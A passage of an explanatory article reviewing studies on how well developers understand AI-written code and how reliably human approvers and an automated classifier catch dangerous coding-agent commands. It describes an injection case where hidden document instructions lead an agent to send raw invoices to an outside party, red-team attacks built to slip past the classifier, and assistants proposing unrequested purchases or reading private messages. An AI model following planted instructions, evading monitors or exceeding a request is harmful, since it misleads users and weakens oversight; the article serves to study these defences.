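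The estimated times come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between tasks, and gives less weight to a few very slow searches. The plain averages show a wider gap, with 37.1 seconds per error in self-written code and 60.4 in AI-assisted code.

By the model's estimate, people searched their AI-assisted code more than twice as fast as unseen code. On a scale from unseen code at the bottom to self-written code at the top, AI-assisted code sits about five-sixths of the way up. Writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them into a program evidently taught people a good deal. The gap between AI-assisted and self-written code is much less certain. The estimated advantage of self-written code is 22%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be large or too small to matter.

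### Ten minutes saved, half a minute lost

On these averages, the AI saved 10 minutes and 10 seconds of programming and added 30 seconds to the error hunt. A participant could repeat the hunt about twenty times before losing the time saved, so anyone who cares only about time would use the AI.

But participants also missed more errors in their AI-assisted code. Each of the 35 participants had four errors to find in each kind of code, for a total of 140 per kind. They missed 28 in their AI-assisted code and 16 in the code they wrote themselves, a difference of about a third of an error per program. The net saving was 9 minutes and 40 seconds per program, so it disappears if each additional missed error later takes more than about 28 minutes to deal with. That calculation assumes four errors in every program. With only one, the threshold would be nearly two hours. A mistake in a payment system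 could easily take that long to deal with, though one in a homework exercise rarely would.

Screen recordings suggest that participants didn't spend any of the ten minutes on checking, since 27 people ran the test suite when they worked with the AI and 25 when they worked without it. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One of them explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

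How far the result applies to ordinary work depends first on the size of the code. Each task required a single *method*, a named block of code that does one job, and anyone who lost track of it could reread it in a couple of minutes. Nobody could reread a 200,000-line system like the one Naur described that quickly. Three participants said they saw little or no difference in tasks this small but expected one to appear as the code grew.

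The hunt also took place in the same session as the programming. Much of the advantage of self-written code came from memory, and people forget code they wrote by hand too. Six months later the gap might have mostly closed, or it might have persisted if people who once designed a solution can relearn it quickly.

Participants also used a far weaker tool than the agents programmers use in late 2026. It was a chat, so they had to explain the problem, copy code into the right place and often repair it. The model was Qwen3-32B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grade calculator, it failed on the first attempt in all ten trials. Oertel and colleagues think a stronger model could reduce people's understanding, because they would need to intervene less often, or improve it, because the code might look closer to what they expected.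 Someone who gives a job to an agent and reads only the summary may be closer to the unseen condition, in which people missed a third of the errors.

The planted errors also meant that the code no longer matched an unchanged description, whereas the trouble at the online shop began when a developer changed the description. To spot that danger, someone has to know what the code relies on, which looking for planted errors hardly tests.

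### When an agent does the writing

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to use one of two AI tools to build a browser version of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. One group had a coding agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject its changes. The other had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, general examples, so those students had to write most of the program themselves. No group worked without AI, partly because the researchers expected that some students would have used it anyway.

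Each student then answered twelve questions about their own program from memory, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. An AI model tailored the questions to each program, and the researchers checked samples of the questions for accuracy.

| Type of question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
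| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The widest gap was in recognition, where students who had used the agent could pick out their own code only slightly better than chance. But recognising a line is different from understanding it, and typing a line makes it easier to recognise later. The 23-point gap on what the code was for is better evidence that the agent group understood less.

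The groups scored about the same on questions about the effect of a change, which come closest to what a maintainer needs to know. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without knowing its code. Scores were about 75%, which left room for a difference, so easiness alone is not a convincing explanation. Some of the questions may have tested general knowledge. In one, participants saw a snippet that looks up part of the page by its name and had to say what would happen if the name changed. A competent web programmer can answer that about unfamiliar code.

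Finally, every student had 20 minutes to extend their own game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, using only the limited chatbot. 84% had not expected to have to change their code again. The groups did about equally well. In the researchers' summary model, the agent group was an estimated 4 percentage points ahead, with a 95% interval from 16 points behind to 24 points ahead.

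Balepur and colleagues explain the tie as two effects that cancelled out. Agent users started from better code, which was associated with a gain of about 18 points in their statistical model, but understood it less well, which was associated with a loss of about 20. This is plausible, but the researchers could randomly assign only the tool, not understanding, so students who understood their code may have differed in other ways that also helped them extend it. The model adjusts for one such difference, scores on a quiz about web programming. On this evidence, an employer who cared only about the next change would have had no reason to take the agent away.

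### What people remember two days later

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 55 computer science undergraduates, nearly all of them beginners in the language C, who had half an hour to solve three short problems. Some had ChatGPT, and the others had Google search with its AI features turned off. Afterwards the students answered ten questions about the tasks and their solutions without seeing their code, and they answered the same questions again 48 hours later. Three markers scored the answers without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

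The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programming, compared with 69% for the other group. On the questions, it scored 41% against 53% straight away and 39% against 52% two days later. The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the gap came from what they had taken in during the session. One question asked for a line of the student's own code. Two days later, 12 of the 29 students in the ChatGPT group could not recall any part of one, compared with 1 of the 26 in the other group.

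Two days is still a short time, and repeating the quiz probably reduced forgetting, because answering a question once helps people remember the answer. The questions also covered both details of the submitted programs and general programming concepts, so the scores do not measure only how well students understood their own code.

The ChatGPT group also finished sooner, spending an average of 16.4 minutes on the problems compared with 24.1 for the others. The group spent about a third less time and recalled about a quarter less. Bergh and colleagues chose not to adjust for time because the AI was the reason these students finished early. That is the right choice for measuring the tool's overall effect, but it leaves the remedy unclear. If the shorter time explains the gap in recall, students could close it by using the time they saved to reread their code. If people learn mainly by working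 out a solution themselves, rereading would help much less.

### Learning a new tool

The best-known experiment in this area, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), tested whether developers learn an unfamiliar tool when an AI helps them use it, which is a slightly different question from whether they understand what the AI wrote. According to InfoQ (2026), the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers who programmed in Python every week but did not know Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They completed two coding tasks using Trio, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on debugging, reading code and the library's main ideas.

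The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers work, the widest gap was on debugging questions. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

The gap is 17 percentage points, which means the AI group scored about a quarter lower. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people practise programming, incorrectly describes it as a 17% reduction. The quiz measured what people had learned about Trio, which they could use in their next program. Balepur and colleagues point out that this differs from understanding one's own code. Somebody could learn very little about Trio and still know exactly what a particular program does, or the reverse.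 The result supports the claim that AI can get in the way of learning, but it is only indirect evidence about comprehension debt.

### Experiments that found no loss

Several experiments have found no clear loss of understanding. Bergh and colleagues cite an early study in which AI help improved beginners' Python coding and made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

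Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, gave 15 graduate students a sports website of about 3,800 lines that none of them had seen before. Each student had up to half an hour to add a feature without AI, then the same time to add a similar one with GitHub's Copilot. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the code. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the job in half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it.

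The students' comprehension scores were 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher. Fifteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The result is also hard to interpret because everyone used Copilot second, after half an hour in the same program, so familiarity alone should have raised their scores. Copilot may have cancelled that gain, or the students may have been getting tired.

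The group of students that scored 52% had just changed the program by hand, without AI, and still missed almost half the marks. A fair assessment of AI has to compare its users' understanding with that level, not with complete mastery.

A 2026 experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, with 21 participants, also found no major difference in comprehension between people who worked with AI and those who worked without it. According to a summary by Oertel and colleagues, some participants who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it, and struggled to answer questions about the code and to apply what they had learned to a new task. An average across all participants can hide such a loss if others lose nothing or benefit.

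The largest experiment with a null result, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to build on. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first stage, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and had to build on it without AI. Those who received AI-assisted code took about as long as the others and produced code of similar quality.

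He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, contrast this result with studies in which AI use led to more technical debt and code that people soon had to rewrite. Borg and colleagues had hoped for 128 people in the second stage but had 75. That gave them an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large effect (about two-thirds of a standard deviation) and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants also interrupted their work, and the researchers mostly had to rely on those people's own estimates of how long it took. The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025, before coding agents were common. Its result is evidence against a large negative effect from the AI tools of that time, but provides little evidence about a small one.

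Borg and colleagues' result also fits with that of Oertel and colleagues better than it first appears to. In the second stage, the developers worked on code they had not written, with or without AI, so the comparison isolates the code itself, and any difference would have been technical debt. Oertel and colleagues tested developers on code they had written themselves. If AI-assisted code is about as easy for newcomers to work with as handwritten code, but its own authors know it less well, then the loss is in what those authors know. A company would notice that loss when it asked an author a question, and Borg and colleagues did not test how well authors could help the developers who came after them.

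### What the people who understood did differently

Oertel and colleagues had two rough measures of how participants used the chat: the share of lines in the finished program that came from the AI, and the share of words in participants' prompts that they had copied from the task description. People who scored high on either measure took longer to find each error, and those who scored high on both did worse than the two separate effects would predict. Participants who rated themselves as more skilled with AI tools were also slower.

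Qiao and colleagues found a similar contrast when they split their students at the median comprehension score. While they had Copilot, students in the upper half switched from writing code to reviewing it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the lower half. The lower half spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's answers, and the upper half spent 8%. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, but then scored 5 points on the comprehension questions, well below average.

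In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, 25 of the 27 agent users pasted requirements from the task into at least one prompt. Those students averaged 65% on the comprehension questions, while the nine who had translated requirements into programming terms averaged 74%. The students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78%, and those who let changes through by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. Students also tended to understand their program better when it was shorter and had fewer comments.

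Shen and Tamkin report a similar pattern among people learning Trio. Those who left all the coding to the AI worked somewhat faster but learned less. The Decoder reports that people who used it for conceptual questions kept learning.

Asking AI for an explanation doesn't guarantee understanding, though. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of how developers use AI to understand code, some participants stopped reading the code and read the AI's explanation instead. One said this took longer and left out vital information that was in the code. Phoenix's plan to regenerate understanding on demand depends on people not reading explanations in place of the code.

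In all of these comparisons, participants chose how to work, so better programmers may have chosen better habits and would have understood more anyway. Students who accepted changes file by file had scored 71% on a web programming quiz before they began, compared with 60% for those who let changes through. In the study by Oertel and colleagues, each extra point of self-rated programming skill, on a five-point scale, went with 37% less time per error. Requiring developers to accept changes one file at a time might therefore not improve their understanding.

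Some habits may plausibly help anyway because people learn from their mistakes. Five participants in the study by Oertel and colleagues said they knew where to look later because of the errors they had made while programming. The people who learned Trio without AI ran into many more error messages than the AI group, and The Decoder suggests that this helped them understand Trio's main ideas. If people learn a program largely by getting it wrong, an agent that gets it right the first time removes most of their chances to learn. Better agents would then produce fewer faults but leave people less able to deal with those that remain.

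People had some sense of what they had missed. In the study by Oertel and colleagues, those who rated their understanding higher found errors faster, and ratings also matched results in the study by Balepur and colleagues. These findings are more encouraging than the research on overconfidence that Storey cites. But 18 of the 33 people who rated both of their programs gave them the same score. Most agent users would also choose an agent again, even though they recognised that they understood less.

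### One person, a few days at most

The experiments mostly test whether one person can answer questions about code or find faults in it soon after working on it. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) reports that researchers most often measure comprehension by asking people to answer questions, predict a program's output, summarise the code or rate their own understanding. For Naur, understanding also included seeing where a new feature belongs. Balepur and colleagues came closest to testing this when they had students extend their games, and they found no overall difference on that task.

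None of these experiments tested authors more than a few days after the work, but the student team that Storey described ran into trouble in week seven or eight. The limited evidence over such periods comes from sources such as the student diaries that Ahmad analysed. A single session also cannot show whether experienced reviewers lose their skill over several years.

A longer delay could narrow the gap, because people also forget code they wrote by hand. But the gap could grow if a developer uses agents every day and each poorly understood change builds on the last. Nobody in these experiments had to work on a fifth or fiftieth change to the same program.

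The researchers also gave their tests without warning. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could hand part of a task to a tool did better at the task but worse on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the memory test in advance, the loss almost vanished, even though they still had to use the tool. A developer who expects to repair the code later may study it much more carefully than a volunteer who doesn't expect to see it again. But many developers never have to repair what they ship, so results from surprise tests may apply well to them.

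People took the tests with no AI or only a limited version of it. In ordinary work they would ask an agent to find the fault, and might find it faster than anyone in these studies. The results therefore describe what people know on their own, which matters most when they have to judge whether an agent's answer is right or notice a danger nobody has asked about.

Results for individuals also can't be applied directly to a team, because often only one member needs to know a given fact. Suppose each of five developers has a 50% chance of knowing some fact about the program, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them knows it is 97%. If AI lowers each person's chance to 40%, the team's chance falls only to 92%. The loss is much larger for an obscure fact. If each person's chance drops from 10% to 5%, the team's chance drops from 41% to 23%.

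Even that calculation overestimates what the team knows, because its members' knowledge is not independent. When a developer writes code by hand, at least that developer has probably come across the awkward facts it depends on. If an agent writes the code and everyone reads the same summary, they are all likely to miss the same things. At the shop, none of the developers knew about the 24-hour limit, and hiring five more who worked the same way would not have helped.

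## Experiments on whether approvers catch bad output

A team that doesn't understand its program can still hope that somebody will stop an agent before it does something obviously harmful. A person who doesn't know the shop's retry code can see that a command would delete the customer database and refuse it, as long as they read the command. Several experiments have tested how often people stop such commands.

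### One dangerous command per session

The largest such test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026). Claude Code is the company's coding agent. Anthropic was about to stop asking most individual and small-team users to approve each action and have an automated classifier check the actions instead. It first tested whether the classifier was at least as safe as a typical user answering permission prompts.

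A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

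The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout the session.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

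| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Keeping both checks would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught but only 5% of those it missed, so they were weakest where a second check would have been most useful. The 5% is a rough estimate because it is based on only six cases.

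### What an approval is worth

Testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands on average. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented rate) and people approved every safe one, about 0.86 in every 1,000 approved commands would be dangerous. The figure would be 0.95 late in a session and 1 with no approval step.

People also reject some safe commands, and this matters too. The general rule is

odds of danger after approval = odds before × (1 − h) / (1 − f)

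where *h* is the share of dangerous commands that the approver stops and *f* is the share of safe commands that the approver rejects. If *h* and *f* are equal, an approval carries no information, however often the person says no. Somebody who rejected one prompt in ten at random would stop a tenth of the dangerous commands without reading any of them.

Anthropic gives no *f* for its testers, but its real users reject 3% of permission prompts, which offers a rough guide:

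| Approver | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous per 1,000 approved, no safe ones rejected | The same, 3% of safe ones rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0% | 1.00 | not applicable |
| Tester, average | 13.6% | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Tester, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier | 89% | 0.11 | 0.11 |

At the late-session rate, 95% of testers would approve a clearly dangerous command, which is close to rubber-stamping. An accident investigator can therefore infer very little from a developer's approval about whether the command looked safe.

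A weak check can still be worth having if it is cheap. Answering a prompt in ten seconds costs about 28 cents at $100 an hour. If an accident costs $20,000, as in the earlier calculation about reading code, each answer is worth $2.72 at the testers' average catch rate and $1 at the late-session rate. So a company with no better check would have been right to keep its prompts. Once the classifier has screened the commands, though, far fewer dangerous ones are left, and people catch only about 5% of them. Each answer is then worth about 11 cents, which is less than it costs even without counting the interruption.

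### Would people do better on their own projects?

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, unlike a developer who sees a command that would wipe out a week of their work. Letting a strange command run in somebody else's test environment may even be sensible. The 13.6% therefore measures how much the testers cared as well as what they noticed. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and most real dangers are less blatant than the commands in this test. It is hard to say whether these factors outweigh the testers' lack of a stake. Even if people on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands, about 0.59 in every 1,000 approved commands would still be dangerous.

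Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells the product that contains the classifier, and agents that never wait for approval can do more work. Anthropic designed the classifier to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, so a test made up of clearly dangerous commands suits it well. In an outside test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks specifically to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Those rates are close to the 11% it missed in the experiment, so easy commands probably don't explain most of its score.

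A more serious gap is that Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the experiment. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. This one does not block everything, since only about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, but a fair comparison needs both *f* and *h* for each side.

The decline from 17% to 5% may well reflect approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that saw the command late may have included more careless people from the start.

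Even if fatigue caused the whole decline in the catch rate, it explains only a small part of the problem, because testers already missed 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, compared with 95% late in one. Cutting the number of prompts might bring the catch rate back up to 17%, but raising it further would require another change, unless people who saw fewer prompts also took each one more seriously.

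Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This is consistent with the experiment, and these users were doing their own work. However, users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the flagged sessions were not a random sample, so the difference may not be entirely due to the classifier.

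### Faults that take work to find

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, had an error that made the supplied checks fail in another two, and had a *silent defect*, an error that passed the checks, in the last two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

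Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did at least one check beyond the required ones in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 of those, the check was general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 35, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but they recognised what it meant in only 30.

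In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask what could go wrong with this particular program, which is close to what Naur meant by understanding. Consistent with this, more skilled programmers did better. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

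Participants in this experiment caught 39% of these subtle faults, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of blatant ones. They probably caught more because two thirds of the agent's answers were wrong, they had been told to look beyond the checks, and they saw some of the answers fail. They also learned how they had done after the first three tasks, and their catch rate rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may have contributed.

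The timing of failures may also matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct answer came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. The result would be worrying if it held up, because in ordinary work a good agent produces a long run of correct answers between failures.

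### Actions that anyone can judge

Permission prompts for programmers are often hard to read, so technical difficulty might partly explain why approvers miss bad output. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds who supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

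People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. Unrequested actions made up 39% of what the assistant proposed but about 21% of what people approved. In a second group, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the person. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, plus three required ones, and people then approved 46% of the unrequested ones. If the system had blocked everything the model referred, it would have stopped every unrequested action, but also three required ones.

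A third group wrote rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved each action individually, although deciding in advance, with no task waiting, might be expected to reduce approval fatigue. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

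Some of these approvals may reflect what people wanted. A traveller might be glad of $12 insurance they hadn't requested. But participants had answered questions about some of the same actions before the day began, and in 56 cases someone who had said "never" to an action then received a prompt for it. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. People in all three groups felt highly in control.

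No real money or messages were at stake in Yan's experiment either. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among those assigned at random. It is unclear why people approved more after writing rules, but they may have felt that the rules had already protected them.

### Rare things get missed

Dangerous commands are rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In the original 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

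The effect also shows up outside the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A command that is dangerous once in 1,000 times would fall into the rarer group.

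Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people speed up when targets are rare, and that they miss considerably fewer of them if they can take back a hasty answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) gives a different answer, based on tracking the attention of 60 people during searches. If haste is the cause, a short delay with a cancel button might let approvers take back some bad approvals, but it would help less if their minds wandered throughout the review.

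The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done was the only remedy that increased the number of rare targets found, but it also led to more false alarms. The failure of paired searching suggests that companies may not make approvals safer by requiring two of them, although two people working separately might do better than two sharing the job.

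A company could copy the successful remedy by regularly planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands among its real prompts, as in Anthropic's experiment, and telling people when they miss one. It is unknown whether this would work for permission prompts, which are usually a line of text and not a crowded picture. Rarity also seems to be only part of the explanation for Anthropic's result. Anthropic's testers had much less to search through than Wolfe's participants, yet they missed 86% of the dangerous commands, compared with the 30% of targets that Wolfe's participants missed at 1% prevalence.

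Human review can catch most errors when they are common. *For the record*, an overview of software that turns speech into medical notes, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That reduction of nearly nine tenths is about as good as that of Anthropic's classifier. The reviewers had good reason to expect errors because there were so many. They were also correcting a draft, which is hard to do without reading it, whereas anyone can press an approval button without reading.

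Such review takes time. In simulations the overview also describes, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Such review also works less well on omissions, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. The shop's first pull request, for example, never mentioned the 24-hour limit.

### Trusting the machine

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, so the rarity of errors can't explain the results.

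| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is a clear case of automation bias. The radiologists could see the image and were trained to read it, yet a wrong AI suggestion cut even the most experienced group's success rate nearly in half. They might perform differently on real patients with an AI product they knew well.

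The idea came from aviation. Aviation Today (2000) reported an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Those with only the instruments responded far more reliably than those who also had the aid.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of such studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people grow complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. A developer who answers an agent's prompts while working on something else is in that situation. The review also found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice or training does not remove it.

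Making people accountable is a popular remedy, and the same group of aviation researchers proposed it early, in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested it on airline pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots more accountable than others had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

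Nobody assigned those pilots their sense of responsibility, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. A company rule that "the approver is responsible" imposes accountability from outside, which is the kind that failed. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember seeing signals that had never appeared, so an approver who sincerely says "I checked that" may be wrong.

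### Changing the prompt

Better prompts might still help if training can't fix the problem. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four prompt designs with 80 volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe.

Many of the unsafe requests looked innocent on their own. In one example, a user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only somebody who knows what went into the file can see the problem.

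The plainest prompt briefly described the action. The second added the exact details of the command, and the third added the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but opened with the user's restriction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, for instance that the attachment contained raw invoice rows. The last column below applies the earlier formula, assuming 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe.

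| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Unsafe per 1,000 approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 0.60 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 0.48 |
| With full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 0.37 |
| With stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 0.28 |

The improvement from top to bottom is large, and most of it came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The figures in the last column are optimistic, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe. People who met one unsafe request in 1,000 would probably catch a smaller share of them.

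Prompts that state consequences also take longer to answer. Fifty would take about 28 minutes, compared with about 14 for fifty short ones. The volunteers saw only accurate statements of the consequences, but in practice monitoring software would have to write them. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 89% of violations. If it missed one, the person approving the action would see a prompt that looked thorough but mentioned no problem.

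In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks with AI agents that had been secretly manipulated, and compared three kinds of warning. Of the people who saw a warning once at the start, 8.6% noticed that something was wrong, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% of those who were interrupted by an alert when the output looked suspicious. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the order of the three is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

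Three quarters of people noticed nothing wrong even when an alert interrupted their work at the right moment. The alert helped much more when the output was easy to check. It raised the share of people who noticed a problem from about 10% to 50% for web search answers, but only from about 8% to 15% for travel bookings. Some people who missed the manipulation said the warnings had made them trust the system more, because a system with warnings seemed well looked after.

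In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) want to improve human approval instead of replacing it. They examined 21 agent systems in April 2026 and found that 15 asked people to approve actions as they happened. They concede that users become "OK-button machines", but argue that only users know what they want, and that an attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool an AI model that checks it.

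Wang and colleagues also cited as evidence the fact that no system in their survey let a model alone decide whether an action was safe. That evidence weakened in August, when Anthropic made its classifier the default for most individual and small-team users. Their point about intent is stronger, because a classifier can recognise a command that deletes a database but cannot determine whether a particular traveller wants insurance. Yan's results complicate even this point, because people who had said "never" often said yes when prompted.

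Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Claude Code goes back to asking for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. People would see few of these prompts, and a larger share would involve something dangerous. Research on rare targets suggests that people should do better under those conditions, but Anthropic's experiment tested them on a single dangerous command among dozens of routine ones.

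## Company and repository records of who still reviews

In experiments, researchers can plant a fault and count who catches it, but the participants know they are being studied. Records of everyday work show what people do when they have deadlines and expect no test. However, no one planted faults in that work, so a recorded approval does not show whether the approver should have refused.

### A company that doubled its output

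The most detailed records come from an unnamed software company that He and colleagues studied. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (code changes added to the main program) per engineer within a year. The company did not limit its developers' use of AI. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of who had used AI tools and when.

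The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90% of its new pull requests as AI-authored, up from almost none. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the average load per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

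People reviewed more than before, although these percentages alone suggest they reviewed less. The table below sets the company's pull requests in early 2025 at 100 and assumes that the percentages apply to the same two periods as the growth in volume.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
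| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that reviewers commented on rose by two thirds, the number they approved without comment nearly tripled, and the number that no human reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, as one would expect if people have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review. Pull requests had also grown, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61, so a typical approval without comment covered more code.

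Some of that silence may be harmless. If an AI reviewer has already pointed out the problems, a careful person who agrees has little to add. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the missing human review resulted from policy, not neglect.

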